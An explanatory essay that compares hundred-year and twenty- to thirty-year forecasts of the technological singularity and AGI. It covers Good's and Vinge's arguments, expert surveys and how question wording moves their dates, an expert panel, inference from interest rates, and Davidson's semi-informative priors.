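# When the technological singularity might come: hundred-year forecasts compared with twenty- and thirty-year forecasts

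## What the singularity is and how its date is forecast

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines are more intelligent than humans and people can no longer predict or control technical progress. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or the usual equations stop working. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" in human history, caused by ever faster technical change. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the term its present meaning in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book.

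### Good's argument and Vinge's definition

The reasoning behind most versions of the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, before Vinge used the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. People would need to invent nothing more, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth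 century.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument for a singularity into three claims. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, it will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that will lead to superintelligence, which Chalmers places as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He supports the first claim partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step after it, which he considers conservative. The claims assume that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban stops people or machines from using the abilities they have.

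A sequence of ever better machines need not explode, however. Suppose the first machine-designed machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next one 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every generation beats the one before it, for ever, and none gets more than about 21% past the starting point. If each generation instead gains a steady 10%, intelligence grows without limit. (Both cases take for granted that intelligence is one quantity that can be compared across systems, which Chalmers assumes only to simplify the argument.)

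Speed can add to the effect. Chalmers describes a version in which computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, though Chalmers thinks it leaves plenty of room above the human level. People still dispute whether the gains would hold up. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that AI improving itself is uniquely dangerous but might not work at all.

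Good was interested in the runaway itself, while Vinge (1993) was more concerned with its effect on human foresight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he defined the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can work through "what if" questions in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did this much faster still would leave human history as far behind as people have left the other animals. Vinge's singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence; without it, he thought, technical progress would yield only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. Besides AI, he considered computer networks that "wake up", interfaces so close that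 their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive by one route or another within about thirty years.

### Which event a forecast dates

Vinge's singularity is hard to forecast. A forecaster has to say when machines will match people, how long they will then take to far surpass them, and when human prediction will break down, and there is no obvious way to test for that breakdown. Most forecasters now date something narrower. In AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, entries from 1993 and 1996 give years for a singularity, while the latest, from 2014 and 2015, give odds for human-level AI.

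The usual name for that target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ a good deal, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects eight related ones. "High-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys, can mean machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is a harder test, requiring AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is further off still, and means AI much better than the best people at virtually all of those tasks.

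None of these has a clear boundary. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can agree that they were once below the cloud and are now above it, even if none of them can say exactly when they entered it. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best AI then available already counted as AGI. Ord uses a stricter standard, but he accepts that the matter is now debatable.

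Transformative AI differs from the other two in kind, because the definition concerns AI's effect on the world and leaves open what the AI is like. It means AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and listed three ways to qualify:

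- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages as of 2016
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky wanted the wider term because AI could change the world that much while lacking many human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might be enough, even if it could do little else.

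People often take "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complains that most readers think it means the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* also notes that some writers use the term for a change on the scale of electricity, and some imply that existing AI already qualifies.

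Even a forecaster with a settled definition has to choose which stage to forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in ordinary products and work, and from when it begins to affect society measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

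### Forecasts as probabilities

A careful forecast of any of these events spreads probability over many years. Ord reproduces a forecast for top-expert-dominating AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. The most likely year is 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His median date, the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, is 2030. He gives a 10% chance that it comes before some point in 2027 and another 10% that it comes well after 2050, or not at all. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038, with a 10% chance that it comes within 3 years and a 10% chance that it does not come within 100 years. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" from Kokotajlo would take it to mean something like three to five, and would miss most of the information in the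 forecast.

Forecasters can also describe the same spread by its hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Some start with these yearly chances and build their estimates from them. Tom Davidson combined such chances into an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, using a method that Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains.

The simplest case is a constant hazard rate. If the chance of the event is 1% every year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 0.99, and the chance of getting through thirty years is 0.99^30, or about 0.74. That leaves a 26% chance that the event comes within thirty years. The chance passes 50% in year 69 and reaches 63% by year 100. At a rate of 3% a year, the chance within thirty years is 60%.

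| Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 69 years away |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 95% | 23 years away |

Someone who holds the 1%-a-year view can truthfully say "perhaps in thirty years" to one audience and "probably within a century" to another, because both statements follow from the same belief. Chalmers came close to saying both in 2010, when he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him but put its chance before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. A constant 1% chance each year from 2010 gives a 26% chance by 2040 and 60% by 2100.

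A 3% yearly chance makes the event more likely than not within thirty years, and a 1% yearly chance does not, so the two views do disagree. Their medians are 23 and 69 years away, but the yearly chances differ by only two percentage points, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the yearly chance of an unprecedented event that finely.

Real forecasts rarely have a constant rate. Ord divides Kokotajlo's spread by US presidential terms: 28% for the current one, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Dividing each figure by the probability remaining at the start of the term gives a hazard of 28% for the current term, 49% for the next (35 out of 72), and 35% for the one after that (13 out of 37). A hazard that rises and then falls makes sense for someone who thinks present methods will probably succeed soon, but that something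 important is missing if they haven't succeeded by 2033.

Using a constant hazard also implicitly assumes that the event will happen eventually. Vinge, though confident, described how it might not. If single neurons do far more computation than most people believe, he wrote, the computers of his day could be ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) less powerful than the brain. Hardware progress might then level off because engineers could not automate the design work it needed, and the runaway would never start. The disasters and bans Chalmers described could also prevent it if they lasted.

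A forecaster who takes such possibilities seriously has to assign some probability to "never", which can make the median date much later. Suppose the 1% view also includes a 20% chance that the event is impossible or permanently blocked. The chance within thirty years drops only from 26% to 21%, but the median moves from 69 years away to 98. If the probability of "never" is above 50%, the forecast has no median date.

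### Near-term, decades and century forecasts

Median dates leave out some information, but they are the most convenient way to sort forecasts. Near-term forecasts have a median less than ten years ahead, decades forecasts about twenty to thirty years ahead, and century forecasts about a hundred years ahead or more. If the yearly chance of the singularity were constant, it would have to be at least 6.7% for a near-term forecast, between 2.3% and 3.4% for a decades forecast, and 0.7% or less for a century forecast. Some forecasts fall between these groups, such as Ord's, with a median of 2038, and the 1% example.

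What counts as a bold forecast has changed. Toner (2025), in *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, recalls that before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within ten or twenty years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky took thousands of words to defend a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. If the yearly chance is constant, exactly 10% in twenty years implies a median more than 130 years away, so a claim that seemed daring in 2016 was compatible with a hundred-year forecast.

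Ten years later, in late 2026, the twenty- to thirty-year forecast is among the cautious ones, although it was once considered bold. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a split within the AI industry between those who think superintelligence might be here in 2028 and those who think it is still 15, 20 or 25 years away. A few forecasters place the start of the change in 2027.

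This is most true of people who work on AI or follow it closely. One reader of Toner's essay replied that when a room of computational physicists was asked whether AI could soon do their jobs, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes".

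## What surveys and markets say, and how the wording moves the date

In surveys that ask experts when they expect advanced AI, the median answer has mostly fallen around the middle of this century. But the same group of experts can put nearly the same event a hundred years away when the question is worded differently.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, asked experts when machines would match a typical person in most professions. It got a typical result. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. A short version of the paper came out in 2014, so the 50% estimate was roughly a thirty-year forecast.

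### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading venues during the previous year. Each person received a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short.

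They asked about human-level AI in two ways. In one version, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 people estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

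The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, which is a twenty- to thirty-year forecast, and a 50% chance of every occupation being automatable by 2116, which is close to a hundred-year forecast.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents put it 69 years later. The survey assigned the questions at random, so a difference of opinion between the two groups probably doesn't explain the gap.

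The same gap appeared in the earlier rounds:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", but at least one forecast moved later. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2050. The 2024 median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, yet by October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems.

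Grace and colleagues are unsure why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have estimated when workers would actually be replaced, despite being told not to.

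Disruption probably can't explain much of the gap between tasks and occupations. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives a pooled chance of 50% for tasks in 2047, but only 20% for occupations in 2051. If fear of disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to think a disruption big enough to stop AI was about 60% likely by 2051. By 2110 the figures are 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations, which would lower the implied chance of disruption to under 40%, but the chance that a lasting disruption has already happened cannot fall over time.

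The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the two dates odd together. Someone who believed both would expect AI to become better than people at everything, including AI research, and then expect two human generations to pass before machines could do every job. He suspected that respondents had not thought very hard about what the world would look like in 2048.

The answers about single tasks support him. In 2023 the pooled forecast was 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but 24 years for doing *every* task, including that one. One would expect such inconsistency from people who answer each question separately, without a worked-out view of the future to connect their answers.

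Who replies may also skew the results. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who do not worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Sarma and colleagues also warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both effects would probably make the published dates too early. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but those who replied could still differ in interest from otherwise similar researchers who did not.

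### Naming a year or naming a probability

The wording matters even when the event stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked every question about dates in two formats and assigned each participant to one. In the "fixed-probabilities" format, people gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the "fixed-years" format, they gave the probability that it would happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

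A person with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way. Here are the median answers from 2023, before any processing, as Adamczewski reports them:

| Event | People who named a year | People who named a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 50% chance within 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
| Every occupation is automatable | 50% chance within 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

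In both rows, asking for a probability produced later forecasts. The most cautious answer, at bottom right, is 10% within 50 years, which would put the median date about 330 years away if the yearly chance were constant. Researchers drawn at random from one population therefore gave answers ranging from twenty years to several centuries because they were asked the question in different forms.

Wording also affects answers to a much more concrete question, when machines could replace retail salespeople. Among people asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Others were asked for the probability by 2043, and their median answer was 50%, so only about half of them put the chance above 50%.

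Nobody has shown which format better captures what researchers believe. Asking for a year works poorly for people who doubt that machines will ever take over every occupation. They have no sensible way to name the year when the chance reaches 90%, and some respondents seem to have entered huge numbers instead. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. Asking for a probability avoids this problem, but the years offered may influence what respondents consider a reasonable answer.

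Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight. The processed answers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task at 2040 (17 years away) in one format and 2057 (34 years away) in the other. The published date of 2047 lies between them.

The shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable than either date. Even the question format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. The cause of the shift is less clear. Forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away, while the forecast for all tasks together moved 13 years closer. Researchers may have become more excited about AI in general after a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4, without changing their minds much about when it could do particular tasks.

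### How thousands of answers become one date

Each respondent in 2023 gave only three points on a probability curve. Analysts had to draw a curve through each set of points and then combine the curves, and both steps required choices that the respondents never saw.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, one of a standard family of lopsided curves, to each person's three points. Two numbers fix the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found cases in which the fit more or less ignored the third point. One respondent had put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, which changed the combined result only slightly.

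The pooling step matters far more. The original analysis took the mean of everyone's probability for each year. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32%, though two of the three think it very unlikely. The median is 5%, which ignores how confident the third person is.

Opinion about occupations is divided in this way. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents' curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, so the mean is well above the median. For 2080 and 2100 there are two large groups, one near zero and one near certainty. By 2500 the effect has reversed. Most curves are close to 100%, but enough sceptics remain to pull the mean below the median, and under the original method the chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

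Adamczewski took the median instead, and combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations because he saw them as two ways of asking the same question. His result was a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends reporting only the 20% and 80% dates, because a single year hides how uncertain people are. He also found that the date for tasks, 2047, had been reported far more widely than the later date for occupations.

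His own dates also need caution. He has very low confidence that pooling answers by the median is better than by the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. Merging contradictory answers also does not recover whatever belief may lie behind them. The 2073 date is a compromise between people who answered different questions, and perhaps few of them would defend it.

His figures for disagreement may be more useful. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 60% or more. Researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of human-level AI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

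### The expert panel of 2026

The surveys from 2016 to 2024 came before most of the recent progress. The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a round held between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

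For this round, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such a person does.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the results instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This test is harder in one respect because a person at the 90th percentile is somewhat less capable than the best.

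The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance of its arriving at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Reports of such a result are likely to shorten it to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by 0.8 puts it back:

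| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 puts the overall chance at 50% in 2057 or 2058, about 31 years ahead. The figures imply a fairly steady hazard rate of around 2% a year, between the 1% and 3% views in the previous section.

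That date is only approximate, because the institute published the median of each answer separately, and quite different panels can produce the same medians. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% that AGI comes this century, with conditional medians of 2035, 2050 and 2070 respectively. The middle expert's overall median is then in the late 2050s. If instead the expert who says 95% names 2050, the one who says 80% names 2070, and the one who says 40% names 2035, the published medians are still 80% and 2050, but the middle expert's overall median is later than 2070.

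The institute asked panelists when more than half of them would *agree* that AGI exists, not when it would arrive. This gives the question a definite answer, which is useful because the arrival of AGI is hard to pin to a date, but agreement could come later than AGI itself. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050.

Readers can easily mistake a forecast of how many experts will choose a scenario for the scenario's probability. In an earlier LEAP question, about how fast AI would progress by 2030, experts forecast what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios. The average forecast for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the report at first presented as its probability. But a forecaster could give that answer while being certain that most panelists would choose a different scenario. The institute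 corrected the report after readers objected (see the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

The panel's dates look surprisingly late beside the 2023 survey. Its conditional median is 2050, against 2047 in the survey, even though the panel answered after nearly three more years of rapid progress and its target is easier, so should come first. LEAP's AGI need not do any physical work and may cost five times as much as a person, while the machines in the AI Impacts question must do everything more cheaply than people. The need for a majority to agree may explain some of this, as may the different kinds of expert in the two groups, but much of it could be another effect of wording.

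In the same round, experts also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to rank technologies. It puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10, which is roughly the comparison that Vinge used for the singularity. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's effect would be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10. Together that is a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture by 2040, whereas the AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists.

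The two figures don't strictly conflict, because one comes from averages and the other from medians, and AI might transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. But someone who read only the impact question would expect a much earlier transformation than someone who read only the AGI question.

### What interest rates imply

Investors, unlike survey respondents, can lose money if their forecasts are wrong. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, proposes inferring investors' expectations from long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn on top of inflation. It argues that these rates would already be high if investors expected transformative AI within about thirty years.

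The argument applies to both good and bad outcomes. People who expect AI to make them very rich have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean little to them then. They would rather spend now and borrow against their future wealth. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, since they won't be around to spend the money. With fewer people willing to lend and more wanting to borrow, the interest rate has to rise.

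Economists express this with a standard formula, which can be written as:

r = ρ + x + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The variable x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich cares half as much about one more dollar.

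If impatience is 1%, extinction risk is zero, γ is 1 and growth is 1.5% a year, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 1.5% but the yearly extinction risk were 3%, the rate would be 5.5%.

Nobody knows when AI might arrive, so a thirty-year bond could cover years both before and after it. Suppose growth has a constant yearly chance of jumping to 30% and staying there. With these numbers, a yearly chance of 1% raises the thirty-year rate from 2.5% to about 3.4%, and a chance of 3% raises it to just over 5%. The increase is modest because a bond is worth most in futures where the boom never comes and money is still scarce.

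On these assumptions, thirty-year rates should be a little under two percentage points higher if investors hold the 3% view (median 23 years away) than if they hold the 1% view (median 69 years away). That is a large difference for a bond trader, and it should be visible if nothing else moved interest rates.

Actual interest rates have been far below the level that a confident near-term forecast would imply. In early 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real return of about 1.5%, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. In 2025 the same kind of bond paid about 2.5%.

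A rise of one percentage point in that time is what one would expect if investors had begun to take AI more seriously, but it is weak evidence that they had. The same return was below zero at the end of 2021 and rose by about two points in 2022, while central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. Government borrowing and ageing populations affect it too. These ordinary causes can move rates by as much as a switch from a century forecast to a decades forecast would.

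The level of rates is no easier to interpret. With γ at 2 instead of 1, the example without AI gives a real rate of 4%, which is higher than the rate in 2025. Economists disagree on the value of γ, so a return of 2.5% could mean that investors expect nothing unusual, or that they expect something unusual but are more patient than the example assumes.

The reasoning itself is also open to objection, because an investor could expect enormous change and still want to own bonds. The formula depends on growth in the consumption of the people who buy and sell bonds. If workers expect to lose their wages to AI while its owners collect the gains, they have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Great uncertainty can have the same effect, because people save in case things go badly.

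Others doubt that investors have considered the question. Pension funds and central banks hold bonds for reasons that have little to do with AI, and prices would reflect an early date only if people who believed in it were willing to bet heavily. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that these people could bet on bond prices falling and would profit as soon as other investors agreed with them. But that might take many years, with losses in the meantime, and anyone who expects extinction gains nothing from being rich when it happens. The low interest rates of 2023 are decent evidence that few large investors were then confident of transformative AI within a decade or two. They are much weaker evidence about whether those investors expected it in thirty years, expected it in a hundred, or had never considered it.

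## Forecasts from the historical record, and why they often give a century

Forecasters can also look at how long comparable achievements have taken, instead of what people expect of AI. This usually gives later dates than the surveys. Few projects as ambitious as AGI have succeeded, and researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s, so the record alone gives little reason to expect success in any particular decade.

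Tom Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 comes from the fullest attempt of this kind, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone could reasonably believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been in isolation since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person hears how much work and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

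### A starting chance, lowered by each failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), the fraction of days with a sunrise after you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. If each year of AI research counts as one attempt at AGI, then after 64 failures the same rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance of success at some point from 2021 to 2036.

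Davidson thinks this is much too high. Applied in 1956, Laplace's rule would have given the founders of AI a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research hardly ever goes like that. He therefore keeps the rule's structure but replaces the starting chance of one-half with a lower one, which he takes from four comparisons:

| Comparison | Starting chance per year |
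|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 |

Davidson finds the top row the most informative. It includes a list of 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, which his cautious figure tries to allow for. The second row checks the method. If every ambitious project got generous odds, the method would predict more world-changing inventions per decade than anyone expects. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess.

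Each year of failure then lowers the chance. If p is the starting chance, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is:

1 / (n + 1/p)

A starting chance of 1 in 300 works like an imaginary record of 299 failures and one success, and every real failure lengthens the record. After 70 failed years, roughly the field's position in 2026, next year's chance of success is 1/370. The chance of failing in all of the next m years is the product of the chances of failing in each. Most of the terms cancel, so the chance of at least one success is m / (n + 1/p + m − 1), where n is the number of failed years so far and p is the starting chance. With a starting chance of 1 in 300 and 70 failed years, the chance of success within 30 years is 30/399, or about 7.5%.

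| Starting chance | Next year | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 7.5% | 21% | 369 years away |
| 1 in 100 | 0.59% | 15% | 37% | 169 years away |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 30% | 58% | 71 years away |

In this version of the rule, the median date is always n + 1/p − 1 years away, where n is the number of years already passed without success and p is the starting chance. That is longer than n, and even Laplace's very optimistic starting chance puts the median 71 years away. Anyone who applies the rule to calendar years since 1956 therefore rules out a twenty- or thirty-year forecast before considering any evidence about AI.

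Some people expect a thing to last as long again as it already has. The list from AI Impacts includes a 2013 analysis by Fallenstein and Mennen that estimated a median of about 60 years until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent, because the field was then about 60 years old. Davidson warns against this shortcut. Someone who sees a month-old building shouldn't expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer. His starting chance includes this kind of background knowledge, which makes his forecast date later.

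Past failure to build AGI justifies less pessimism than one might think. Seventy years of failure reduce a starting annual chance of 1 in 300 by only about a fifth, to 1 in 370. Someone who cites those failures to argue that AGI is very unlikely in the next few decades must be relying mostly on a prior belief that it would take centuries. The same failures lower an optimist's estimate much more, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72.

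### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so it seems odd to give each year the same weight. In a second version of the method, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one try. He estimates that this total grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of researchers in the United States as a whole between 1930 and 2014.

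Each calendar year of AI research then counts as roughly two and a half years of ordinary research. The 64 failed years up to 2020 become about 159, and the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 become about 40. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, the formula gives 40/498, or 8%, compared with 4% using calendar years. The extra past failures lower each new try's chance of success, but there are enough extra tries to come that the overall chance still rises.

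His third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system as a try. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Versions based on estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution gave higher chances, and he settled on a central figure of 15%.

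To combine the three versions, he gave each a starting weight of 30%, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had given AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100, so even the highest estimate puts the median date after 2100.

The choice of starting year matters too, mainly for people with a high starting chance. Davidson considered starting the count in 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, because earlier failures might tell us little. If tries are counted by the amount of research done, and the starting chance is equivalent to 1 in 100 per year, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25%. One could also start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their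 work since then. That lowers the chance to about 0.2% if every year counts equally, but weighting years by how much technical progress they contained reverses most of the drop.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the approach as "useless", because no event in AI research counts as a clear-cut first try with a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that it is unrealistic to treat AI research as a series of separate tries with the same chance of success. He also simulated a process in which AGI takes several steps in sequence. The yearly chances of AGI were much lower than the simple rule's at first, but within a factor of two of them after about fifty years. This result holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. Someone who knew that nine of ten steps were complete, or only one, should expect a very different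 date.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, described asking people with twenty years in a branch of AI what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. In 2012 he guessed 5–10% for the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few AI veterans at a conference roughly agreed.

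If twenty years covered 5% of the distance, the whole distance would take 400 years, leaving 380 to go. If they covered 10%, it would take 200 years, leaving 180. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

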